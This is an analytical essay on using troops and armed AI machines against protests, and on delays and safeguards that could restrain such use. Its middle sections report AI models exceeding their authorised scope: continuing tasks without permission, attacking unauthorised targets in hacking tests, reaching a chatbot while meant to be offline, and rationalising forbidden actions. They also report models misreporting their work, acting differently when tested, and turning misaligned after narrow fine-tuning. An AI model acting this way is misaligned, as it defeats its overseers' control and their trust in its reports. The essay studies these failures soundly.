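The time needed to prepare soldiers restrains governments less than it could, because they often send soldiers without preparing them properly. The Marines sent to Los Angeles in 1992 had about a day of riot drill, and those sent in 2025 had a few days. Even a short delay can matter, since a riot may end on its own within a week, but a leader in a hurry can cut the training.

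Units that miss combat training become less ready for war. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, concluded in July 2003 that combat units could not stay proficient while on domestic missions, because the work gave them little chance to practise combat skills. The Cato Institute quotes them and former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, who called the military's part in the drug war "detrimental to military readiness". Guard deployments can also weaken the police they are meant to help. Lengyel said that many police officers belonged to the Guard, so calling them up for the unrest of 2020 took them from their departments.

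Domestic deployments take too few troops from the armed forces as a whole to stop a determined president. Hegseth has capped the Washington force at 3,500 people, less than 1 percent of a Guard that had about 450,000 members in 2020. Even that year, when the Guard mobilised more than 120,000 people for the pandemic, civil unrest and missions abroad, Lengyel said none of its federal missions suffered. He had an interest in saying so, since he was arguing for a larger Guard, but a president considering a deployment would have heard this assurance from the officer best placed to warn him.

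### Beijing, 1989

In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand political reform, and huge crowds supported them. The government declared martial law on 20 May and ordered troops into the city. Residents surrounded the trucks and argued with the soldiers, who turned back without shooting. General Xu Qinxian, commander of one of the armies, had refused to lead his men against the protesters. On the night of 3 June the army returned with tanks and permission to fire, and killed at least several hundred people.

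Chinese leaders later blamed the 1989 Tiananmen shootings partly on a shortage of tear gas and rubber bullets. This was convenient because it made a decision to kill people sound like a supply problem. They could have waited for equipment or left the square alone. But the army did have very few ways, beyond shouting, to control the crowd without shooting.

The troops' unfitness for crowd control did not keep these leaders from using the army. It may have helped delay them for two weeks, though the soldiers' reluctance probably contributed as much to the failure in May. Unfitness also made the final assault bloodier. Afterwards the government set out to fix its lack of riot forces. It expanded the People's Armed Police, a constabulary force created in 1982, and gave it riot units and equipment. In the late 1990s it moved 14 army divisions into the force. When riots broke out in Lhasa in 2008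 and in Ürümqi in 2009, armed police led the response.

China has not needed to repeat its army's 1989 assault, and has not done so. Its leaders do not have to win elections or worry about independent courts, so the case is weak evidence about how a democratic government would behave. But it suggests that a government frightened by what its soldiers did may respond by getting better at using force.

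### Los Angeles, Chicago and Minneapolis

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles, President Trump took about 4,000 California guardsmen into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection. He also sent about 700 Marines from an infantry battalion, although the Marines' mistake in nearby Compton in 1992 was a strong reason to hesitate.

The Marines, however, mainly guarded federal buildings, while police did most of the work of dispersing and arresting protesters. When Marines detained a man who had crossed a tape line, they handed him over to civilian officers. These limits kept them away from most of the tasks that infantry do badly, but also helped the government argue that the troops were not enforcing the law.

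California sued, and in September 2025, after a trial in Newsom v. Trump, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by using troops for security perimeters, traffic blockades and crowd control. The evidence showed that the troops' training material had listed crowd control and riot control as forbidden, but that their superiors had told them a constitutional exception allowed both. The troops' ability to do either task had not improved. An appeals court soon put Breyer's order on hold.

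In Trump v. Illinois, decided in December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to allow a similar Guard deployment near Chicago while the case continued. Trump had relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces". The administration read this to mean civilian federal officers, but the Court thought it probably meant the regular military. Trump would therefore have to show that he could lawfully use regular troops to execute the laws and that they would not be enough. On 31 December he said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

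The Chicago deployment failed in court because of a statute, not because anyone doubted the guardsmen's skill. The ruling may even encourage the use of combat troops. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use regular troops more often than the Guard.

Trump came close to using regular troops a few weeks later. In January 2026, an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Protests grew, and Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act. The Army told about 1,500 soldiers of the 11th Airborne Division, which trains in Alaska for Arctic warfare, to prepare to deploy. Military police would have been a more natural choice for handling crowds, and press reports soon said the Army had alerted some of them too.

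Trump did not send the paratroopers that winter, and the reason is unclear. He may have doubted that they could do the job, but other explanations are at least as good. Later that month federal agents shot dead a second person, Alex Pretti, and the outcry made the immigration operation a political problem. The administration then scaled the operation back, and 1,500 soldiers would have been of little use to a president trying to calm the city, even if they were good at policing.

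### What troops may do in Washington and New Orleans

The Guard has been in Washington since August 2025, and its mission now runs to January 2029. Nearly 3,100 members were there in early November 2026, down from a summer peak of about 5,000. In memos of 29 October, Hegseth gave them up to 60 marked patrol cars, tactical vehicles, boats and light towers. Troops who support operations against gangs and drug dealers may carry rifles as well as pistols, but not in Metro stations.

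The memos also keep the ban on arrests and forbid troops to chase cars at high speed, share equipment with the police or gather intelligence. According to Nieberg, troops on the boats may not fire their service weapons, and a federal officer must be on board to help with any arrest. The Guard may not use helicopters for the mission either. In June 2020 a Guard helicopter flew low over protesters in Washington, and Lengyel ordered an investigation. Hegseth may have remembered that embarrassment or seen no need for aircraft.

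The limits on arrests and chases are the best sign that the informal barrier still has some effect. As Voss and Hickey explain, Trump claims that a single statute lets him both mobilise guardsmen for Washington and choose their mission. On that reading, the wording would leave him almost free to decide what they do, so the administration could have asked for much more. If he believes that, the ban on arrests is a choice, and one sensible reason for it is that most guardsmen do not know how to make an arrest properly.

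The troops may make no arrests because that makes the deployment easier to defend in court. The District of Columbia sued in September 2025, arguing that the deployment illegally uses the military for law enforcement. A lower court sided with the city, and an appeals panel heard arguments on 14 October 2026, two weeks before Hegseth signed the memos. The police may also prefer to make their own arrests, since an officer from Georgia who goes home in three months would be inconvenient to call as a witness.

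New Orleans had a similar arrangement, although Louisiana's governor had asked for the troops. As many as 350 guardsmen patrolled tourist areas for eight months. Slayton (2026) reported in *National Guard ends eight-month deployment to New Orleans* that they had few police powers and helped with less than one arrest a day. The most embarrassing incident in the article was a soldier losing a rifle in a hotel bathroom. The guardsmen also did some crowd management, directing pedestrians during Mardi Gras, but nobody in the crowd was protesting against them.

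If commanders gave these troops easy work because they were unfit for harder work, their unfitness limited their tasks but did not keep them off the streets. It may even have made long deployments easier. Soldiers who stand at a station or help tourists cross the street are unlikely to cause a massacre, so a president can leave them there for years. When a large protest starts, he already has armed troops in the city and can change their tasks with a memo.

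### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers cannot count the deployments that a president decided against after a private conversation. Voss and Hickey record federal deployments since 2017 for purposes other than disaster relief. They include missions ordered but not yet begun, but leave out a president's public warnings that he might deploy troops. They also exclude guardsmen whom governors use under state authority alone, and they often cannot find out what limits the troops were under. These choices are reasonable for a tracker, but anyone using it to study restraint would see mostly cases in which restraint failed. The standby orders of June 2020 and January 2026 are unusual because soldiers moved or packed, and reporters noticed.

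Even when a decision not to deploy becomes public, there are usually several reasons for it. Suppose a historian found 15 crises in which a president considered using troops but held back, and in all 15 his lawyers had doubts, his pollsters were nervous and his generals worried about bloodshed. The generals' worry might have decided every case, or the president might have held back each time even with better-trained soldiers. The historian couldn't tell which from the list of crises alone.

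The reasons people give are not much help either. An officer who thinks an order is illegal, or suspects that his soldiers would refuse it, may prefer to tell the president that they lack the training, because that is a polite objection that accuses no one. A president who fears losing votes may also prefer to say that this is a job for the police. Claims of unfitness could therefore appear in the records more often than unfitness changed a decision. They could also appear less often, because generals do not like to say in public that their soldiers would do a job badly.

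A better test would compare similar crises before and after a force learned to handle crowds. The Guard reaction forces allow a rough version of this test, because every state's force was supposed to be ready by April 2026. If unfitness had been holding governors and presidents back, they should now send guardsmen to protests more often than they did to similar protests before the training. But the training came under a president already more willing than his predecessors to use troops at home, and while the courts were still deciding how far he could go. A rise in deployments over the next few years would therefore fit the theory without proving it. A steady or falling number would be more informative, because it would suggest that something other than poor training had been limiting deployments.

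## How quickly an armed machine could be changed from war to crowd duty

Guard forces needed months to prepare for riots, but a commander could send an armed drone new instructions by radio in seconds. Finding out whether the drone behaves properly above a crowd would take much longer. Any estimate of how quickly a machine can be switched to crowd duty should therefore include both the time to install the change and the time to learn whether it works.

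To convert a combat machine to crowd control, its owner might have to change its written instructions, the thresholds at which it raises an alarm or acts, its model weights, its sensors, its training data, and the weapon or other equipment it carries. Somebody then has to test the result. No army is publicly known to have taken an armed robot through all these steps and measured how it treated a crowd. The evidence covers separate steps, and much of it comes from language models rather than weapons.

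### Instructions and rules

Reassigning a simple machine might mean shrinking the area in which it may fire or requiring an operator to approve each shot. An operator can enter these settings in minutes. Newer designs would take orders in ordinary language. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for technology that directs drone swarms according to commanders' orders. One successful team planned to use an OpenAI model to turn voice commands into machine-readable instructions. The contest concerned combat, but such a system could presumably also take orders about a protest march.

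Speed does not help if the order is ambiguous. The Marines in Compton acted at once on the words "cover me", but misunderstood them. "Minimum force" is much vaguer than "cover me", because the minimum depends on who is there and what they are doing.

An AI model may also fail to follow a clear instruction. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, which had been planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1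 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work and less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An army would want a weapon that pushes through obstacles, but in a crowd the best decision is often to give up, for instance to let a looter go when the only way left to stop him is to shoot him.

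Tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, support the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave it simulated hacking tasks. In 29.2 percent of runs, it attacked unauthorised targets by tampering with software they relied on, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. In some tests, Astra continued even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. In its written reasoning, it sometimes noted that an action was outside the permitted scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

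This evidence does not show that an armed drone would ignore its rules, but these models were among the most capable of 2026, and their maker had strong commercial reasons to make them follow instructions. A government that wants to be sure of restraint would do better to take away the means of harm, because a drone without ammunition cannot shoot anyone, regardless of its instructions. Throckmorton took this approach in Detroit when he told guardsmen to unload their rifles.

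### Decision thresholds

A detector typically scores each person in view on how likely he is to be a threat, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. Changing the threshold takes seconds. AI companies already use adjustable caution of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

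Choosing the right number is harder because it depends on how many of the people in view are dangerous. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people. Suppose also that an army uses it first in a battle zone with as many fighters as civilians, and then over a large protest.

| | Battle zone | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people | 500 | 10 |
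| Harmless people | 500 | 9,990 |
| Dangerous people flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Harmless people flagged | 5 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 8% |

The last row follows from the formula for the share of alarms that are right, *cd* / (*cd* + *fh*), where *d* is the number of dangerous people, *h* is the number of harmless people, *c* is the share of dangerous people the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless people it flags. At the protest this is 9 / (9 + 99.9), or about 8 percent.

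The detector has the same software and error rates at the protest as in war. It becomes unfit for crowd duty only because harmless people at the protest outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. A soldier who has come from a patrol makes much the same error when he expects someone reaching into a coat to pull out a pistol.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more threats. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60 percent of threats and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless people. At the protest it flags six dangerous people and about five harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are right. It also misses four people who might hurt someone. If 99 percent of its alarms were to be right, as in battle, and it still had to catch nine out of ten threats, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 110,000. That error rate is roughly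 1,100 times lower than the original detector's, and changing the threshold will not achieve it.

The sums also assume that the detector checks each person once. If it checked everyone once a minute and its mistakes were independent, about 45 percent of the harmless people would set off at least one false alarm within an hour. In practice the mistakes would cluster on people carrying things like flagpoles and camera tripods, so fewer people would set off an alarm, but some would do so repeatedly.

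The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. If the machine fires at every alarm, it shoots at about 100 harmless people. If an officer has to check each alarm first, at 20 seconds each, the checks take 36 minutes, and most of the dangerous people may have moved by the time he gets to their alarms. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to accept a machine's recommendations. An operator who learned to trust this detector in battle, where its alarms were right 99 times in 100, would be wrong about 11 times in 12 if he trusted them at the protest.

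Nobody can know in advance how many people in a crowd are dangerous, and the number can change during an afternoon. If Reicher and Stott are right that indiscriminate force unites a crowd, a machine that acted against people it wrongly identified as dangerous would make more people hostile. Its threshold for identifying someone as dangerous might therefore suit the crowd at noon and be wrong by three o'clock.

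### Fine-tuned weights

If new instructions and thresholds are not enough, engineers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For crowd control, these might be several thousand scenes from marches, each labelled with what a good officer would have done.

The training itself can be short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned language models on 5,400 examples of computer code in 43 steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly. A job of that size probably takes hours. Collecting 5,400 good examples of crowd policing would take far longer, partly because experienced officers would disagree about many of them.

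Fine-tuning can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. It then gave violent or power-hungry answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also asked other models to finish neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed his trust. After training on secure code, one model wrote about ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code it wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

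Of the 12 openly available models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, only two showed the effect consistently after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Small models that run on board a drone may therefore be less prone to it than a large model at headquarters that directs a whole swarm.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the side effect usually appeared late, after a model had learned most of the new skill. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused it, stopping the training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. But when they trained models to give reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this while keeping that much of the skill. They suggest this is because bad medical advice is closer than bad code to questions about hurting people. Decisions about when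 to use a weapon are presumably at least as close, so the result for code may not apply to them.

Training for crowd duty would normally teach restraint, and none of these experiments shows that good examples make a model violent. The greater danger comes from the training that made the machine useful in war. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. A machine with such a fault would still have it when sent to a protest. Training scenes taken from police operations like the one at the poll tax march could also teach the model to treat the whole crowd as an opponent.

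Later corrections may repair only part of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. It became more honest than it had been before the fine-tuning, but between 20 and 25 percent of its answers were still misaligned, which an engineer testing only for honesty would have missed.

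A state that uses the same machines for war and for crowds would also need to change them back. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers trained a mid-sized model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the sound answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the answers similar in length, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could go bad again. An army that retrained its machines between missions might easily mistake an accident of the data for a cure.

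Researchers still disagree about why narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, is that a model finds a general tendency to misbehave easier to learn than a narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists others, such as the intentions that the training examples imply, and reports that scores for the same answers vary substantially with the judge. It may eventually be possible to anticipate misalignment before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly gave better general behaviour for an equally good fit to the training data. This does not rule out a benefit from stopping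 early, which gives up some of the fit.

All these experiments scored written answers, so they give little evidence of how often a fine-tuned weapon would hurt someone. But they do show that engineers can't assume changing one behaviour will leave the others unchanged.

An army could avoid retraining in a crisis by keeping two versions of the weights, one for war and one for crowds. Rao and colleagues used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. An operator could swap files like these in minutes, provided engineers had already done the slower work of training and testing both versions.

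### Sensors and perception data

A drone that can find a tank in a field may be poor at seeing hands in a crowd. People at a march block one another from view, hold up banners and umbrellas, and bend down for reasons other than picking up stones. These conditions differ from those the drone's model was trained on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. In the example of the detector, if this shift raised the share of harmless people wrongly flagged from 1 to 3 percent, there would be about 300 false alarms at the protest, and only 3 percent of all alarms would be right.

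Probasco and Jang note that companies already advertise drone software as able to tell unarmed civilians from combatants. Even if the software does this well, police need to make a different distinction, between people who are threatening or attacking others and people who are not. A man at an American protest may be carrying a gun legally and threatening nobody, while an unarmed man may be kicking someone on the ground.

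AI systems have also performed poorly in war zones, even at the jobs they were bought to do. Toh and Ayoub report that American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made many errors and failed under fairly basic jamming. In Gaza, they write, Israel used mistaken AI-generated intelligence about militants' identities and locations in strikes that killed scores of civilians, and errors in facial recognition contributed to wrongful arrests.

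A ground robot must also move among people, and the models that control robots do not work reliably in new settings. They have improved, and in 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had not been part of their training. But in the same year Senyu Fei and colleagues, in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested models that succeeded at about 95 percent of a standard set of simulated tasks. When they made modest changes, such as moving the camera or starting the robot's arm in a different position, success fell below 30 percent in the worst cases. The models also tended to ignore the wording of their instructions, which they had hardly needed for the original tasks. Newer models may do better, but these tasks only involved moving household objects on a table, not dealing with frightened or angry people.

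An engineer can fit a different camera in an hour or so. Collecting good training data takes longer, because serious riots are rare and each city, season and kind of protest looks different. Police forces have large archives of body-camera footage, but it shows crowds from chest height and would be of limited use for training a drone. Actors can stage a protest, as the guardsmen in Hawaii did, but a model trained on that footage may learn how actors behave rather than how real crowds do.

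### Payload

The payload is the only part that cannot be changed by radio. On a small drone with a standard mount, an operator might swap an explosive for a tear gas canister, a loudspeaker or a searchlight in a few minutes. But a drone built to fly into its target and explode is useless for controlling a march, and an armoured vehicle with a heavy gun would need a new turret. The owner must also have bought the crowd-control equipment in advance, a problem the Guard's response forces had with shields.

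Less-lethal payloads are also dangerous. A canister dropped from a height can fracture a skull. A sponge-tipped round flies more slowly than a rifle bullet and drops sooner, so the gun's aiming software needs new settings for it. With the old settings, a shot aimed at someone's legs would fall short, and a hurried correction might cause the next one to hit the person in the face.

Taking the weapon off is quicker and safer than replacing it. An unarmed drone can still film a crowd, broadcast which streets are blocked, or show a commander where someone has fallen. It would be little use against a man with a knife, but a police officer could deal with him.

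### Testing

Installing all the software changes might take less than a day if someone had already prepared them. Testing whether they work would take much longer, depending on how rare failures must be. To be 95 percent confident that its machine wrongly injures someone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, a government would need to observe about 3,000 realistic encounters without such an injury. At 50 encounters a day, this would take two months. One failure would lengthen the trial, and a later change to the model's weights could mean starting again. Simulations can run thousands of encounters overnight, but they only show how the machine responds to crowd behavior that a programmer imagined.

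One wrongful injury per 1,000 people isn't a demanding standard. A machine that dealt with 500 people at each march could meet it and still wrongly injure someone at every second march.

Good results in one test may not carry over to another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the AI Security Institute's hacking simulations seemed to show the opposite. Both may be right, because they tested different tasks under different conditions, but a buyer who had read only one result would have been misled. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned model a standard test of whether it would comply with harmful requests and saw no strong sign of trouble, because its fault was to give harmful answers to innocent questions.

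Some models also behave as if they can tell when someone is testing them. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a machine is careful only in exercises, its owner learns very little when it passes one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a company that was raising money and under pressure from a close rival, so it had strong reason to hurry. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about how quickly machines can be changed. OpenAI caught a bad version in testing before the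 public could use it and released a replacement within two months, faster than the Guard could prepare its response forces. But OpenAI has thousands of skilled staff and was testing software that it could stop from a keyboard.

Stopping a model can also take time. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Both periods were longer than the shooting in the Bogside, which lasted about ten minutes.

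A government can also skip the tests. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians, while Hegseth demands that it buy new technology faster. A president could probably send machines to a protest tomorrow with new instructions and no evidence that they were safe.

### Machines that police and armies already use on crowds

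The machines that governments actually send to protests are simpler than the ones in these arguments, and people control most of what they do.

Drones that drop tear gas are the best established crowd-control machines. Israeli forces used them in 2018 against Palestinians protesting near the fence around Gaza. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used them against farmers marching towards Delhi, some of whom flew kites to try to tangle the rotors. Software keeps the drone steady, but a person decides where it flies and when to release the gas. The operator needs no practice at holding a line or swinging a baton. However, he can gas a whole street without looking anybody in the face, and from above he may not see that the people have nowhere to go.

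Remotely aimed guns rely more on software. In November 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed gun turrets above a Palestinian refugee camp and in the city of Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Soldiers operated them from a distance and chose whom to shoot at. AI helped track a target once it was in view, which made the soldiers more likely to hit it. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, also makes aiming systems for soldiers' rifles, so war and crowd duty already share some of this technology.

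Most patrol robots carry no weapon. In 2023 and early 2024, New York's police tested a wheeled robot with cameras in the Times Square subway station, accompanied by officers. In 2021, Singapore tested robots that looked for people smoking where it was banned or gathering in groups larger than pandemic rules allowed. The robots displayed a warning and alerted officers, who decided what to do. A Chinese company, Logon Technology, advertises a spherical police robot that it says can carry tear gas and a net launcher, but the advertisement is weak evidence that such a robot can pick the right person out of a crowd.

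Some of what instant reconfiguration requires already exists. Operators can change a machine's instructions and thresholds within minutes, engineers can swap the weights of an ordinary AI model almost as fast, and a small drone can carry gas one day and something deadlier the next. An army could plausibly also keep a tested crowd-control version of its drones ready, with suitable payloads in a warehouse and a person approving each use of force. After a year or more of preparation, a well-organised army might then make the switch in a day. It is still conjecture that a machine could leave a battle, read a mixed crowd correctly on its own and keep to minimum force, or that its owner could know on the day of the switch that it would do so.

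As long as people steer the machines, the old difficulty of using combat troops on crowds also remains, because the operators are combat troops. An infantry drone pilot has learned to find an enemy and hit him before he gets away. If his battalion gives him a drone loaded with tear gas and sends him to a protest, the machine may be ready by the afternoon, but he has had no more training in crowd control than a rifleman.

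## Whether the lost delay could be rebuilt on purpose

Turning soldiers into passable police takes time, outsiders can see it happening, and many people have to cooperate. Nobody designed these obstacles as safeguards. If a software update replaced the retraining, all of them could disappear. A legislature could require similar obstacles for machines, such as a waiting period, a public announcement or approval from several people.

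A deliberately imposed delay would be more fragile than the original. A government that skips riot training has soldiers who remain bad at handling riots, as the Marines in Compton did, but if it skips a waiting period, its machines work just as they would have after the wait. An artificial delay is therefore useful only if someone uses the time to test the machines or challenge the deployment.

### Separate models for war and for home

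A state could keep one AI model for war and another for domestic duty, and ban the war model inside its borders. The domestic model would never learn to hunt people. But an operator can swap model files in minutes, so the rule would cause little delay unless different organisations held the two models. A civilian ministry could own the domestic model and the machines that run it, and the legislature could refuse to pay for machines that can run both models.

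This would not stop a government from sending its combat machines to a protest unmodified, much as presidents have sent infantry with a day of riot training. Separate hardware is harder to get around, because nobody can remotely arm a drone that has no weapon mount. But two fleets cost more than one, and an army short of money will want machines that can do both jobs.

China's People's Armed Police is a human example of this separation, and the country's leaders can use it with less hesitation than the army. Separate models might likewise make domestic force less deadly without making governments slower to use it.

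Forethought suggests geofencing, which restricts a machine to certain places. For example, engineers could program a combat drone not to fire inside its own country. However, someone could feed the drone false position signals, and the army would want an exception for defending its bases.

### Signed configurations

A digital signature would let a machine check who approved its software. The approving body runs the model weights, settings and standing instructions through a formula that produces a short number called a hash. Changing one weight changes the hash. The body signs the hash with a secret key. Before the machine starts, a chip recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check fails, the machine does not run. Phones check their operating systems in much the same way.

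Forethought also proposes requiring several people to authorise some uses of autonomous weapons. Suppose each of five officials has a 20 percent chance of approving an abusive request. If one official decides alone, the request is approved 20 percent of the time. If any three of the five must sign, that falls to about 6 percent, and if all five must sign, to 0.03 percent. But these figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one president appointed all five and dismisses anyone who refuses, requiring five signatures may protect the public little better than requiring one.

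Officials can also sign an unsafe configuration, and a valid signature may not control what a commander tells the machine to do afterwards. If he can give orders in ordinary language, he can tell the machine to clear a square without changing the signed software. The signed configuration would therefore need limits that no order can override, such as which weapons the machine may use and where. In tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke clear limits after reasoning that it could, so engineers would do better to put these limits in hardware or conventional code than to rely on the model to follow them.

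Under related Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical code, and software teams must record the models, versions and main datasets they use to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such records would help investigators after a bad deployment but would not prevent one. Forethought wants full logs of government AI use and automatic alerts to courts or congressional committees. Those alerts might at least reach someone outside the chain of command while the machines were still operating.

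### A compulsory test and waiting period

American policy already requires a new review when some weapons change roles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces can use them. Before the second approval, the officials must verify that engineers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions and that lawyers have reviewed it.

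The officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving it from a battlefield to a protest would almost certainly require a new review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the directive's previous version, calls the review "incredibly rigorous" but notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

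The directive does not address domestic use. It requires operators to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but does not mention the stricter rules for the use of force that govern troops at home. The legal reviews it requires must consider domestic law, which could include the Posse Comitatus Act. It sets no minimum time for a review.

Most of the machines that governments send to protests would not need approval from the three senior officials. The directive does not apply to unarmed machines, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, from the approval. An army could move a remotely piloted tear gas drone from war to a march without asking the officials, although ordinary testing rules would still apply. A drone that selected people to gas without an operator would need their approval, because the exemption for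 non-lethal autonomous weapons covers only those used against objects.

Even when the review applies, the deputy defense secretary can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The directive also requires tests showing that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. This is sensible, because they may need to correct dangerous behaviour, but it would also let them change the weapon's role faster.

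A president can change the directive, and in 2026 President Trump ordered an update. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

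Congress could put the requirements into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would help decide who may order a killing, but it would not necessarily delay sending armed machines to a protest.

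The Pentagon is trying to remove delays from other weapons programmes. A memo on anti-drone weapons, described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials to treat delay as an "operational risk" and to reuse earlier approvals and test data where relevant. Reusing tests makes sense when a weapon will do the same job in similar conditions. It would be a mistake for a machine moved from a battlefield to a protest march, because the mix of dangerous and harmless people would be very different.

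If Congress set a fixed waiting period, it would have to decide when the period begins. If the law required only one wait, before certification, an army could complete it in a quiet month and keep the machines ready for the next riot, as states do with their Guard reaction forces. A 60-day wait before every deployment would preserve the delay, but the riot would probably be over before the machines arrived. Congress could instead require thorough testing once, then a wait of two or three days before each deployment. That might give a judge time to hear an emergency challenge, but not to hold a trial.

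### Public notice

In January 2026, reporters learned that the Army had told paratroopers in Alaska to prepare to deploy to Minneapolis. Reporters would have far less to notice if the government used a software update to switch machines from combat to crowd control. A law could require the government to announce each change of role and state how many machines it covers, where they will go, what weapons they carry and who approved it. The machines could also have markings that show people in the street whether they are armed.

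Courts could enforce the rule if the law gave residents or states a right to sue, and journalists could compare the official notices with videos from the street. But a notice published after the machines arrived would do little for the first people they hurt. An early notice might also frighten people away from a lawful march, which governments might welcome.

The Pentagon's record on openness is discouraging. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through review under the earlier directive, an official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). That October, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials still would not discuss which weapons the new rules covered. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without disclosing the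 change publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the new version, AI would start some actions while humans monitor it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit details of how a weapon chooses its targets. But telling a city that 40 drones with tear gas are coming would not reveal those details.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

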